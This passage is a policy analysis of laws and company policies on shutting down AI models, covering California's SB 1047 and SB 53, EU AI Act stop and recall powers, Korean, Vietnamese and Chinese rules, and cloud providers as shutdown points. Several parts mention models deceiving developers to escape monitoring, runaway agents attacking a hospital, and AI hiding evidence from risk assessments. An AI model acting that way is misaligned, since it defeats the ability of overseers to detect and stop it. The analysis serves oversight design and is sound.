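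The final definition also had a gap that looks accidental. Read literally, it counted a fine-tuned copy as a derivative only if the fine-tuning took no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Most fine-tuning costs far less. Under that reading, a version that a developer had cheaply fine-tuned and was running on its own servers would have been neither a covered model nor a derivative, so the shutdown duty would not have applied to it. A court would probably have avoided this result, since the bill called for a liberal interpretation in line with its purposes.

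A full shutdown applied to models but not to the separate programs that act on their requests, so an agent's program could still have finished carrying out earlier instructions.

### Would the duty have ended open-weight releases?

In an early letter to legislators, CalChamber (2024) objected that developers "must build full shutdown capabilities into their models" and might be liable for uses they had no control over. It argued that this would make it harder for companies to publish their models' weights. It thought liability should rest with a user who intended harm, since a developer could not foresee or block every possible misuse.

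The privacy committee's staff replied that the bill now required developers to be able to shut down only the models they controlled. They wrote that "the open source community can rest easy" because downloaded models would "not contain an immutable kill switch".

Each side was right about a different version of the bill. When CalChamber wrote its letter in the spring, the definition of full shutdown could be read as covering everyone's copies of a model, and a developer that took this reading seriously could not safely have published a covered model. By August, the shutdown duty was no longer an obstacle to publishing weights.

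The amendments did not resolve the complaint that developers would be responsible for other people's uses of their models. Before releasing a covered model, a developer had to take reasonable care to prevent the model and its derivatives from causing critical harm, and it could not release the model if the risk was unreasonable. Once weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the weights. The June version made the original developer responsible for modified copies unless someone else had fine-tuned them with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computing power that made a model "covered". The committee's staff doubted that any developer could guarantee safety across such a wide range of fine-tuning.

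To support this, they cited leaked figures, which they warned might be unreliable, indicating that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that a model processes). OpenAI stated that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, which the staff put at roughly 200,000 tokens. A change in behaviour might therefore need about one 65-millionth as much text as the original training. A small change is not necessarily dangerous, but the figures suggest that a developer's responsibility would have extended far beyond the point where its own testing was very informative.

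Later amendments softened this. The final text required reasonable care rather than a guarantee, and excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. Open-weight developers might still have had good reason to fear the bill, but mainly because of its rules on what a company could release.

Exempting published weights also weakened the bill's protections, because the shutdown duty applied least to the models that would be hardest to stop if they proved dangerous. A developer that published its weights had to be able to shut down fewer copies than one that kept them private. The alternative, requiring developers to be able to stop every copy, would in practice have banned open releases of the largest models. The legislature relied instead on the risk assessment before release. That choice is defensible, but if the assessment was wrong, nothing in the bill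 would have helped anyone stop the copies.

CalChamber also warned that the bill would hinder California companies in developing technology that could protect people against dangerous models from places "beyond California's control". Whether or not the bill would have had that effect, such models do exist outside any one state's reach, and a shutdown duty on local developers cannot stop them.

### Were "promptly" and "full" workable?

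The bill required developers to be able to shut down "promptly" but set no deadline. "Promptly" could mean minutes for a developer's own servers and longer for machines in a rented data centre, and a court would have had to decide what was reasonable in each case. The pipeline rule's 30-minute limit is stricter, but a fixed limit may suit one kind of system and not another. The bill also directed developers to consider industry best practice and federal guidance, which might over time have given "promptly" a more exact meaning. Until then, a company could not have been sure that its system was fast enough, and an auditor would have had little to measure it against.

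The word "full" was clearer, but it described only the most drastic measure. The bill required a developer to be able to stop everything it controlled. It did not specifically require the developer to prepare milder, graduated steps, although the general duty to adopt appropriate safeguards might have led it to do so. The provision on critical infrastructure did mention the shutdown of "particular covered model derivatives", which suggests that the drafters expected companies to stop some versions while leaving others running. A company that could only shut everything down at once could still have met the letter of the duty, but it would have had good reasons never to use that ability.

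CalChamber's most detailed complaint about workability concerned the limited duty exemption. A developer had to decide before training whether a model would lack hazardous capabilities, but it could not test a model that did not yet exist. CalChamber called this a "perpetual catch-22". The committee's staff agreed that the exemption was confusing and quoted the complaint in explaining why it should be removed. Removing it addressed CalChamber's objection but extended the shutdown duty to more models.

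### Did opponents misdescribe the bill?

The privacy committee's staff wrote that the bill had produced much "misconception". They denied that it would create a licensing regime, ban models above a certain size or impose heavy costs on startups. They noted that its requirements applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing power to train.

CalChamber overstated its point about the exemption when it claimed that the catch-22 would prevent developers "from training frontier models altogether". The exemption had been optional since April 16, so a developer that could not certify its model as harmless could still train it by meeting the other, possibly burdensome, requirements, including the shutdown capability.

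It is harder to judge whether developers had to build a switch into the model itself. No version of the bill explicitly required one, but if a company had to be able to stop a copy on someone else's computer, a mechanism inside the model was about the only conceivable way to do it. The term "kill switch" did not come only from opponents. In April, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), by the staff of the Senate Judiciary Committee, summarised the duty as the capability to carry out "a full shutdown or a 'kill switch'". Months later, the Assembly committee assured people that the models they downloaded would contain no such switch.

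Other opponents said little about shutdown. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, argued that the bill favoured the largest existing models and products built on them over new competitors, according to the committee analysis reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 1047* (2024). Wiener answered that the duties applied to "a very small handful" of developers and followed practices that leading companies had pioneered. A coalition of trade associations warned of inconsistent state and federal rules and said the bill went further than any other country's law. Eight of California's 52 members of Congress signed a letter against it, predicting "very little public safety benefit", according to TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*.

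OpenAI also opposed the bill. Two of its former employees wrote to the governor that the company claimed to follow most of the bill's requirements voluntarily, and that its opposition cast doubt on those commitments. OpenAI replied that they had mischaracterised its position. The bill's supporters included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, whose AI company, xAI, might have fallen under it.

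### Is a switch useful if the company alone decides?

The privacy committee's analysis opened by quoting current and former employees of AI companies, who wrote that the companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". If so, it seems strange to leave the shutdown decision to those companies.

Encode Justice, which supported the bill, wrote that developers should monitor their models after release and be ready to deal with new risks, "including shutting down the model if necessary". On this view, the main danger was that a company would want to shut down its model but be unable to do so in time, just as PG&E could not shut off the gas in time at San Bruno. A shutdown capability prevents that even if the state has no part in the decision.

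The bill would also have made it harder for a company to ignore a problem. It required the company to set out its shutdown conditions in advance, when it was under less pressure, and then follow them. Employees who saw the company break its own rules could have told the Attorney General. In a lawsuit, a court would have considered how the company's protocol compared in quality with those of comparable developers. These provisions would have helped most where the conditions were specific, such as a promise to stop a model within an hour if it copied its own weights to an outside machine.

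The duty's weak point was that each developer wrote its own conditions for a shutdown. The bill set no minimum, so a developer could promise to shut down only after confirming that its model was causing mass casualties. The Attorney General could argue that such a protocol fell short of reasonable care, but would most likely do so after a disaster. Even a good protocol would help little if an incident's source was unclear. A developer could follow its protocol faithfully and still wrongly conclude that the model intruding on a hospital's network was someone else's. SB 1047 gave no official the job of checking that conclusion or of bringing the developer, the cloud company and the hospital together to find the source.

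### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In his veto message, he objected mainly to choosing which models to regulate by their size and cost. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that a law that ignored them could make the public feel safer than it was. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether people were using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law.

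The governor's message described the bill as requiring "certain safeguards and policies" and did not mention shutdown. Its objection to the thresholds would also apply to the shutdown duty, since a duty covering only the largest models would not address a dangerous small one. But the governor took no position on whether developers should have to be able to shut down their models, or on who should decide when to shut them down.

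## Disclosure duties, stop buttons and market withdrawal, 2024 to early 2026

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a working group of academics and policy experts to advise on frontier models. Its final report, in June 2025, focused on transparency, and Wiener drew on its recommendations for a narrower bill, SB 53. Between 2024 and early 2026, the European Union, South Korea and Vietnam also adopted general AI laws, and China added to its rules for AI services. Some of these laws require companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or fit a stop button to certain products, and others let officials take a service off the market. None requires a developer to be able to shut down a frontier model and every copy it controls.

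### The shutdown disclosure that California dropped

In July 2025 the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection drafted an amendment that would have required large developers to disclose whether they could still shut down a model under their control during a critical incident. The committee's staff analysis, *SB 53* (2025), calls this "a disclosure requirement only" and notes that, unlike SB 1047, the bill would not require developers to keep that ability. A developer could have complied by disclosing that it could not shut its model down.

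Even so, the disclosure would have been useful. A hospital or power company choosing a supplier would want to know whether the developer could shut down its model, and few developers would have wanted to publish a "no". State officials would also have learned before an emergency which companies could stop their models. But a "yes" alone would have been weak evidence, since outside audits of the companies' safety protocols were not due to begin until 2030.

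The final law left out the disclosure. A September analysis of the near-final text by the committee's staff, also titled *SB 53* (2025), lists ten subjects that a large developer's published safety framework must cover. The closest to shutdown is how the company identifies and responds to critical safety incidents. The staff wrote that the legislature had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, partly by simplifying the disclosures, but they did not specifically explain why the shutdown item was removed. The same round of changes removed the audits and lowered the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million.

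The Senate accepted the result 29 to 8 on September 13, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), and Newsom signed it on September 29. This made California the first state with a law aimed specifically at frontier AI safety, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, the same computing threshold as SB 1047, and places its main duties on those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it every year. They must also publish a report with each new model and regularly send the state a confidential summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report serious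 dangers.

SB 53 gives the state some indirect power over shutdown by requiring large developers to comply with their own frameworks, much as the "implemented as written" clause would have done in SB 1047. If a company's framework promised to take a model offline after a certain kind of incident and the company kept it running, the state could seek a fine. But no company has to make such a promise, and a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

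SB 53 does not let the state ask a court to order a shutdown either. As Perez notes, the only injunction available under it protects whistleblowers, whereas SB 1047 would have let the Attorney General seek one against a developer. The California Legislature acknowledged in its findings that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care" (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

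### Incident reports and what a state can do with them

A developer in California has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster response coordinator. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell "an authority" within 24 hours. The developer may choose any law enforcement or public safety agency that has jurisdiction and suits the incident. Two companies facing the same danger could therefore alert different agencies, neither of which would know about the other report.

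The legislature also narrowed what counts as an incident. The July version required a developer to report any theft of a model's weights, and any loss of control that caused injury or property damage. Under the final text, theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or bodily injury, although catastrophic harm also counts. In the hospital example from the first section, SB 53 would not require a developer that discovered the theft of its weights to tell the state until the stolen copy had hurt someone or caused catastrophic damage. SB 1047's 72-hour reporting duty did not depend on such harm.

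Developers must report one category of incident even if it causes no harm. This is when a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. These reports are a sensible early warning of loss of control, but 15 days is a long time to wait for them.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same wording for deceptive models but allows developers only 72 hours to report, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and developers will report to an office within the Department of Financial Services. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. It is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, which begin in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar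 on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could at least check whether a company can carry out any shutdown it has promised.

None of this lets a state do much during an incident. California's Office of Emergency Services must review the reports it receives and may pass them on, and from 2027 it will send the governor and legislature an anonymised annual summary. Perez finds that neither California's law nor New York's specifies how the recipient should respond to a report, ensures that it has the necessary expertise or lets it interrupt a model. More generally, state AI laws require developers to report, assess or disclose, but give no power to stop a running system. In a Lawfare article that Perez cites, Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena argue that reports may stay inside state agencies that lack the authority and resources to act on them.

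Sending the reports to an emergency agency still has one advantage over sending them to the Attorney General, as SB 1047 would have required. Emergency managers already know how to coordinate hospitals, utilities and police. With technical staff and legal powers, the agency could plausibly become a lead responder, but for now it only receives reports of AI incidents, perhaps two weeks after the developer discovers them.

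### The European Union's stop button

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product that people use, such as software that ranks job applicants, and it may be built on a general-purpose model from another company. The Act requires a stop button only for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in employment, education and credit, as well as safety components of some products.

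Under article 14(4)(e), the company that supplies such a system, called the provider, must design it so that the person overseeing it can "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt "in a safe state". The Act does not define a safe state or explain how to reach one. Whether a stopped AI agent is in a safe state would depend on which part someone had stopped and what had happened to its unfinished tasks. The button also does not shut down the underlying model, so if an employer stops its recruitment software, the model's developer continues to serve everyone else.

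Article 26(5) also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to monitor it and to stop using it if the deployer has reason to think that it presents a risk even when used as instructed. The deployer must also inform the supplier and the national regulator. Perez objects that the supplier writes the instructions and that the deployer gets no independent means of discovering such risks. The duty would help a hospital whose own diagnostic software had gone wrong, but not one dealing with an intruding agent, because the hospital is not that agent's deployer.

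The duties can also fall on a company that is poorly placed to carry them out. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies it legally becomes the provider. The original supplier must then give the new provider information and technical help, but only for complying with the Act, and Perez notes that these duties are meant to help get a product approved for sale, not to help stop it. The new provider's position is similar to that of the reseller in the first section's example, which sells a model under its own terms but depends on the developer for knowledge of it.

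Neither the stop button nor the duty to suspend applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but standards bodies were late writing the technical standards and member states were late setting up the authorities that companies needed. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) therefore postponed them to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to August 2, 2028 for those that form part of regulated products. Systems already on the market by those dates will generally be exempt unless their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

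### Taking a model off the European market

Officials in the EU can restrict a product's availability, but they cannot press the stop button or order someone else to. If a national regulator finds that an AI system presents a risk, it can require the operator to fix, withdraw or recall the system by a deadline of at most 15 working days, and can impose measures itself if the operator does too little. A recall can include disabling a system that customers are already using, so regulators can indirectly have a running system turned off. But a deadline of up to three weeks is better suited to a faulty product than to an emergency.

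The July 2026 regulation moved some of these powers to the AI Office, a department of the European Commission. The office now supervises most systems supplied by the company that developed the underlying model, which seems to include a frontier developer's own chatbot. It can inspect premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5 percent of average daily turnover. A national regulator that suspects a breach can ask the office to investigate, but the office has up to four months to say whether it will. The office must send the company its preliminary findings before formally finding a breach.

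Article 93(1)(c) lets the Commission request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, a category that includes frontier models, or withdraw or recall it. Although this is called a request, a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The European Commission's *Article 93* requires all such requests to be "necessary and appropriate". Requests for measures that reduce a model's risks must also follow an evaluation that has raised serious and substantiated concern.

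The Commission has been able to use this power since August 2, 2026, and was reportedly preparing investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical dialogues with companies as the "first tool of choice" and says the Commission may turn to formal powers if dialogue is not enough. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office may open a further structured dialogue before requesting a measure, and the Commission can make any commitments the company offers legally binding. This process is a reasonable way to settle a dispute about a company's testing, but it is not designed for emergencies, such as a model attacking a hospital.

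Models released before August 2025 also have a transitional period, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Even when the Commission can order a withdrawal at once, its effect is limited because the developer can keep selling the model outside Europe and cannot recall published weights.

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, deals more directly with a developer's own decision to stop. Companies may sign it to show that they comply with the Act, and the European Commission says most of the relevant ones have done so. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory that cannot determine that a model's risks are acceptable must hold the model back, restrict it, withdraw it or recall it, "as necessary". The company itself makes that determination. An appendix lists risks that signatories must consider, including people losing the ability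 to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". A signatory therefore has to consider whether it could still stop its model, but the measure does not require it to build and test a particular means of doing so.

| EU provision | Who acts | What it can stop | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop button, article 14(4)(e) | The supplier builds it and the user's staff press it | One high-risk system | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
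| Duty to suspend, article 26(5) | The organisation using the system | Its own use | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Withdrawal or recall of a system | National regulators or the AI Office | Sales, and in a recall also use | Available, though the main high-risk rules do not yet apply |
| Withdrawal or recall of a model, article 93(1)(c) | The Commission | Availability on the EU market | Available since August 2026 |
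| Code of Practice, Measure 4.2 | The developer | Availability on the EU market | Applies to companies that signed |

The Act links these layers mainly by requiring people to notify one another. A user tells the supplier, the supplier tells its distributors and customers, and the supplier reports serious incidents to a regulator within two to fifteen days, depending on severity. Perez observes that the Act sets the order in which these parties learn of a problem but not the order in which they act, and that nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped. A lead responder would set the order of action and confirm that the system had stopped.

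### Emergency shutdown in Korea, Vietnam and China

South Korea has had a law on the emergency shutdown of AI since 2020, four years before SB 1047. Article 60 of its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization covers AI among other digital technologies. The head of any central government agency may ask a developer, service provider or user to activate an emergency shutdown if necessary "to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies". The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to.

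Korea's government can thus order a shutdown, but the article does not require any company to build an emergency shutdown function. The science and technology minister may publish minimum standards for one and recommend that companies adopt them. A company that cannot carry out an order could presumably plead good cause. The article also gives every agency head the power to order a shutdown, without saying who should use it or which company to approach first. Perez doubts that a power spread this widely could work in a real emergency.

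Korea's newer Framework Act on AI, in force since January 2026, does little to close this gap. The minister can order a company to stop breaking its safety duties, but only after an investigation. The Act mentions the emergency shutdown power, created more than four years earlier, only once, in a provision that funds research into how to implement it.

Article 12 of Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence, in force since March 2026, requires developers and providers to respond promptly to a serious incident by fixing, temporarily suspending or recalling the system, and to notify the authorities. Organisations and people using the system must report the incident and help put it right. The authorities verify what happened and guide the response. When necessary, they can require a suspension or recall without waiting for the company to fail to act.

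Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibilities in any national law. Article 12 is also the only one of these provisions that gives officials both a role in managing the incident and the power to order a stop. However, it does not require companies to prepare a means of shutdown, so its value depends on what they have already built. For systems already in use when the law took effect, companies have 12 months to comply, or 18 in health care, education and finance. During that time, the authorities can have a system suspended or terminated if they determine that it risks causing serious harm, even if no incident has occurred.

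China's powers come from its system for controlling online information. Under measures in force since 2023, a company that finds its generative AI service producing illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it and correct the problem, for example by further training the model. If the company refuses to make corrections or the circumstances are serious, regulators can order it to suspend the service. A second set of measures, in force since July 2026, covers AI services that imitate human companionship. A provider that discovers a major security threat must limit the service's functions or stop providing it, and must keep the relevant records. Regulators can also order the provider to stop the service, and can fine it up to 200,000 yuan.

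These orders would cut customers off quickly, but they close a service without necessarily halting the model behind it. Several departments can also issue them under different laws. For services from outside mainland China, however, the 2023 measures direct the national internet regulator to notify other bodies so that they can take technical measures. Perez notes that AI laws rarely tell one public body to enlist others. The provision is meant to block foreign services, but an official leading the response to a runaway agent would need a similar power to call on other bodies.

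### How rare binding stop requirements are

Perez compared these provisions in a survey of forty AI governance instruments. The survey was limited to laws, agreements, standards and company policies whose main purpose was to govern AI systems or services. It excluded laws on existing activities that now involve AI, such as traffic codes, and laws that ban a particular output, such as sexual deepfakes, and it did not cover every country. Perez counted a stop requirement if it let an authority order an interruption, required a company to carry one out or required that a means of interruption exist. Suspending one user while the service continued for everyone else did not count.

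Seven of the forty contain a binding requirement: the EU's AI Act, Korea's two framework acts, Vietnam's law, China's 2023 and 2026 measures, and California's AI Transparency Act. The California requirement applies when a business licenses an AI system and modifies it so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. The supplier must revoke the licence within 96 hours of finding out, and the business must stop using the system. California has no binding rule on stopping AI that escapes its developer's control.

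The figure of seven in forty somewhat understates how common stop requirements are. Thirteen of the forty are state laws on companion chatbots, which are very similar but which Perez counts separately. Another twelve are international instruments, technical standards and corporate commitments, most of which could not bind anyone. Of the remaining fifteen, all national or regional instruments, nearly half (seven) have a binding stop requirement.

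Of the seven, only the EU's AI Act, Korea's informatization act and Vietnam's law provide for stopping a running system. The others provide for ending a service, a licence or a violation. The EU's stop button and duty to suspend do not apply until at least December 2027, so for now Korea and Vietnam are the only places in the survey where an official can directly order a running system to stop. Such an order might be hard to enforce beyond a company's local business, because the leading frontier developers are in the United States and China.

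Perez also looked at who decides when to stop a system. Only two provisions depend on a risk assessment by someone other than the regulated company. These are Korea's provision on imminent harm to life and Vietnam's transitional power over existing systems. Under the others, the company judges the risk itself, or officials must first establish that it has broken a rule. None of the forty instruments specifies who may allow a system to restart or on what evidence. After San Bruno, California's utilities commission took months to decide on a restart.

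### What developers promise about a model already running

Companies could fill some of these gaps voluntarily. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers committed not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below defined thresholds. The commitments are not legally binding and contain no procedure for stopping a released model, though "deploy" could be read to include keeping one running.

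The developers' own safety frameworks have the same gap, according to Perez. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy commits the company to delaying development and deployment in some circumstances, which depend partly on what its competitors are doing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework provides for halting further development of a model that reaches the highest risk level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework provides for judging a model's remaining risk before release and withholding the model if that risk is unacceptable. None of the three sets out how the company would stop a model that customers were already using.

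Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard of 2022 is older and more general, but more practical. Development teams must describe how they would return a system to an earlier version or turn off individual features, and how long each step would take to reach every place the system runs. They must also ensure that the people overseeing a system can understand when and how to interrupt it. This resembles a plan for a graduated response, and the timing requirement is more specific than SB 1047's "promptly". But the standard is an internal policy, and it does not require teams to build a shutdown capability.

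In September 2026 the US president and executives of six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord that recommends four layers of internal controls and outside audits. It does not mention halting an AI system. Technical difficulty is unlikely to explain the omission, since the developers already run the servers on which most of their customers use their models.

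A written shutdown procedure would still depend on the company recognising when to use it. Anthropic's policy warns that AI systems able to automate research may do much of the analysis behind the company's risk assessments and may be very good at hiding evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence for such analyses. Perez considers those standards a poor defence against such systems.

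## Cloud providers and data centres as a second point of shutdown

A developer's shutdown procedure does not help if the developer misses the danger, refuses to act or cannot reach the copy that is causing harm. Every copy of a model runs on physical machines, which often belong to someone else, so some lawmakers have tried to give the owners of those machines a shutdown switch of their own. European trading venues have a similar switch for when a trading firm cannot cancel its orders. SB 1047 would have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to cut off their customers. In May 2026, British MPs proposed letting a minister order data centres to shut down.

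### What the owner of the machines can do

A cloud provider controls the software that starts and stops the servers it rents out. A data centre operator may supply only space, electricity and cooling to tenants that bring their own servers. Such an operator can cut the power to a tenant's servers but usually cannot log in to them.

In an emergency, a cloud provider first has to work out which customer is responsible. Its billing records show who pays for each machine. If a hospital reports an attack from an internet address, the provider can match the address and time to an account. This could lead investigators to a stolen copy of the model that the developer could not find. But the account may belong to a reseller with thousands of its own customers, or to an innocent company whose password the attacker has stolen. An attacker can also relay traffic through machines in other countries.

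A cloud provider can see how many chips a customer is using, how much power they draw and how much data they exchange. Tens of thousands of chips that run near full power for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a large model. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, and the load rises and falls with demand. These measurements don't normally show which model is running, so a stolen frontier model may look much like a legal open-weight model of similar size. To tell them apart, the provider would have to inspect the customer's files or the machines' memory. Encryption may prevent that, and some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory even while they process it.

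Once it has found the right account, the provider can suspend it. This stops the customer from managing its machines or renting more, but machines already running may continue until the provider stops them too. Cutting their network connection prevents an agent from reaching other systems and preserves the contents of memory for investigators. Shutting the machines down ends the computation but erases that memory. The weights remain on disk in every case, so the customer can start again if the provider restores access.

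Cloud companies' standard terms generally let them suspend a customer immediately if its activity threatens their systems or other people. They routinely cut off customers for sending spam, hacking or not paying, so the basic ability already exists. It is harder to cut off a very large customer quickly without stopping the wrong systems.

### What prevents a clean stop

One physical server often runs programs for several customers, so cutting its power stops all of them. A cloud provider can usually avoid this by stopping only the suspect customer's virtual machines, the software-defined computers that share the hardware, but a landlord that controls only the electricity cannot. Stopping only that customer may still affect many people, because the customer may serve thousands of businesses from a single copy of a model.

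Large services also keep backup copies in several regions and use software that restarts a failed machine's work elsewhere. If the provider doesn't disable that software first, the software may treat a deliberate shutdown as a fault and restart the model in another region. The customer may also have a copy with another provider.

Essential services may depend on the same machines, and the hospital under attack might keep its own records on them. In a Commons debate in June 2026, Chi Onwurah, chair of the science and technology committee, cited an estimate that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 percent of Britain's public cloud market. According to the transcript in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), Onwurah added that the government does not track how much it depends on the two companies. A minister who wanted to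 shut down one of their sites might therefore be unable to find out which public services would fail.

Contracts often require data centres to keep their customers' business secret, which makes it harder for a provider to investigate or warn others. In February 2026 the Conservative MP Bradley Thomas asked how this fitted with the rapid incident reports that a new cyber security bill would require (Parallel Parliament, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting)*, 2026). The bill would require a first notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72. A law can override a confidentiality clause, but providers would still be unable to report customer activity that they have no means of observing.

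Providers also have commercial reasons to hesitate. A provider that shuts down a model by mistake could lose a major customer and be sued. Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI, so a provider may share the developer's interest in keeping a model running. If a developer owns its data centre, there is no separate provider to act as a second point of shutdown.

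### SB 1047's clause on computing clusters

SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), set two technical tests for a computing cluster. Connections of more than 100 gigabits per second had to link the machines, and their combined theoretical capacity had to be at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, a cluster would take 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days, to perform the 10^26 operations that made a model "covered". Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so training would take longer.

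The clause applied when a customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. The operator then needed written policies and procedures for doing the following:

- recording the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number;
- assessing whether the customer intended to train a covered model;
- checking the information and repeating the assessment before each further use on that scale;
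- keeping the internet addresses from which the customer accessed or managed the cluster, with dates and times;
- keeping records of these steps for seven years and giving them to the Attorney General on request;
- being able to "promptly enact a full shutdown" of any resources the customer was using to train or operate models under its control.

The customer checks resemble those that banks make to prevent money laundering. They would have helped the state find a company that was secretly training a powerful model, because even a company that ignored its own duties under SB 1047 would have needed to rent a cluster.

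The legislature widened the shutdown duty during the summer. In June, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the duty covered only resources that a customer was using to train a covered model. The final text added resources used to operate models and dropped the word "covered", so an operator had to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or operate any model, however small.

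The clause left the operator free to decide when to use this ability. Developers had to publish their conditions for a shutdown, undergo audits and report safety incidents, but cluster operators had none of these duties. Only developers had to consider whether a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure, although a cloud provider may know even less than a developer about what its customer's service supports.

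An operator could be fined up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for later ones, capped at $10 million in total for related violations. A customer training a covered model would use more than $100 million worth of computing, so a provider could lose much more by wrongly cutting off such a customer than by being unable to do so. The Attorney General could also seek an injunction, as with developers.

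The clause's most serious gap was its size threshold, because a thief running a stolen model would fall far below it. The cloud company might well have been able to stop the thief anyway, but SB 1047 would not have required it to prepare to do so, or even to ask who the customer was.

### The British amendment

The British proposal would have let a public official close data centres that hosted dangerous AI. In May 2026, MPs proposed adding this power to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, as reported in Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. The bill updates the rules on protecting essential services from cyberattacks and extends them to large data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, led the effort and worked on the text with a campaign group, according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. Eleven other MPs sponsored the amendment: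 seven from Labour, two Conservatives, one from Plaid Cymru and one independent.

The text appears in UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). It would have allowed the government to make regulations giving the Secretary of State "last-resort powers" to order the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system that a data centre "used or deployed". The minister would have needed reasonable grounds to believe three things:

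- someone or something had compromised the security or operation of an important network or information system;
- the use or operation of such an AI system had caused or contributed to this, whether or not the system was acting autonomously;
- there was a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, significant damage to national security or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

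The regulations would also have required data centre operators to install any equipment they needed to obey an order, maintain secure communication channels with the minister and hold regular emergency exercises. Before reopening after a shutdown, a data centre would have had to report on the incident and take steps to prevent another. The text did not specify who would decide whether those steps were sufficient.

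Failing to meet these requirements would have been a crime. If the minister reasonably believed that an operator was breaking them or about to break them, officials could have closed the premises, turned systems off or taken "any other action necessary" to control the risk. The text did not expressly make it a crime to disobey a shutdown order, a strange omission for an emergency power.

The minister would have had to report to Parliament within seven days of giving an order and try to arrange a debate in each House. Sobel told MPs that any operator who received an order could immediately challenge it in the High Court, according to the official record, Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network/Information Systems) Bill* (2026). But the text let the court cancel or vary requirements and award compensation only when officials had stepped in to enforce the rules. An operator that obeyed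 an order would presumably have had to seek ordinary judicial review, where compensation is much harder to win.

The amendment combined a shutdown duty, a power to order shutdowns and compulsory drills, which made it more complete than SB 1047, but it would not have created a lead responder. The minister would have had no new authority over developers outside the data centre or over the organisations under attack, and nobody would have been responsible for tracing an attack to the right data centre. A separate amendment would have required technical information about AI-related incidents to be sent to the government's AI Security Institute within 72 hours, which might have helped to trace attacks.

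### What happened to it

On June 16, 2026, the technology minister Kanishka Narayan told the Commons that the bill already allowed the government to give orders to regulated organisations when a compromised system, or the threat of one, endangered national security. Such an order could require an organisation to "cease using and isolate an AI model". This power was broader than Sobel's in that it covered threats as well as actual compromises, but it did not come with compulsory switches or drills. It was also unclear how far an order could go. In February a Liberal Democrat MP had proposed stating that orders could require organisations to disable hardware or software, as recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 43* (2026).

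Narayan agreed to meet Sobel, who did not push the amendment to a vote. The Commons rejected all three amendments it voted on that day and passed the bill, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

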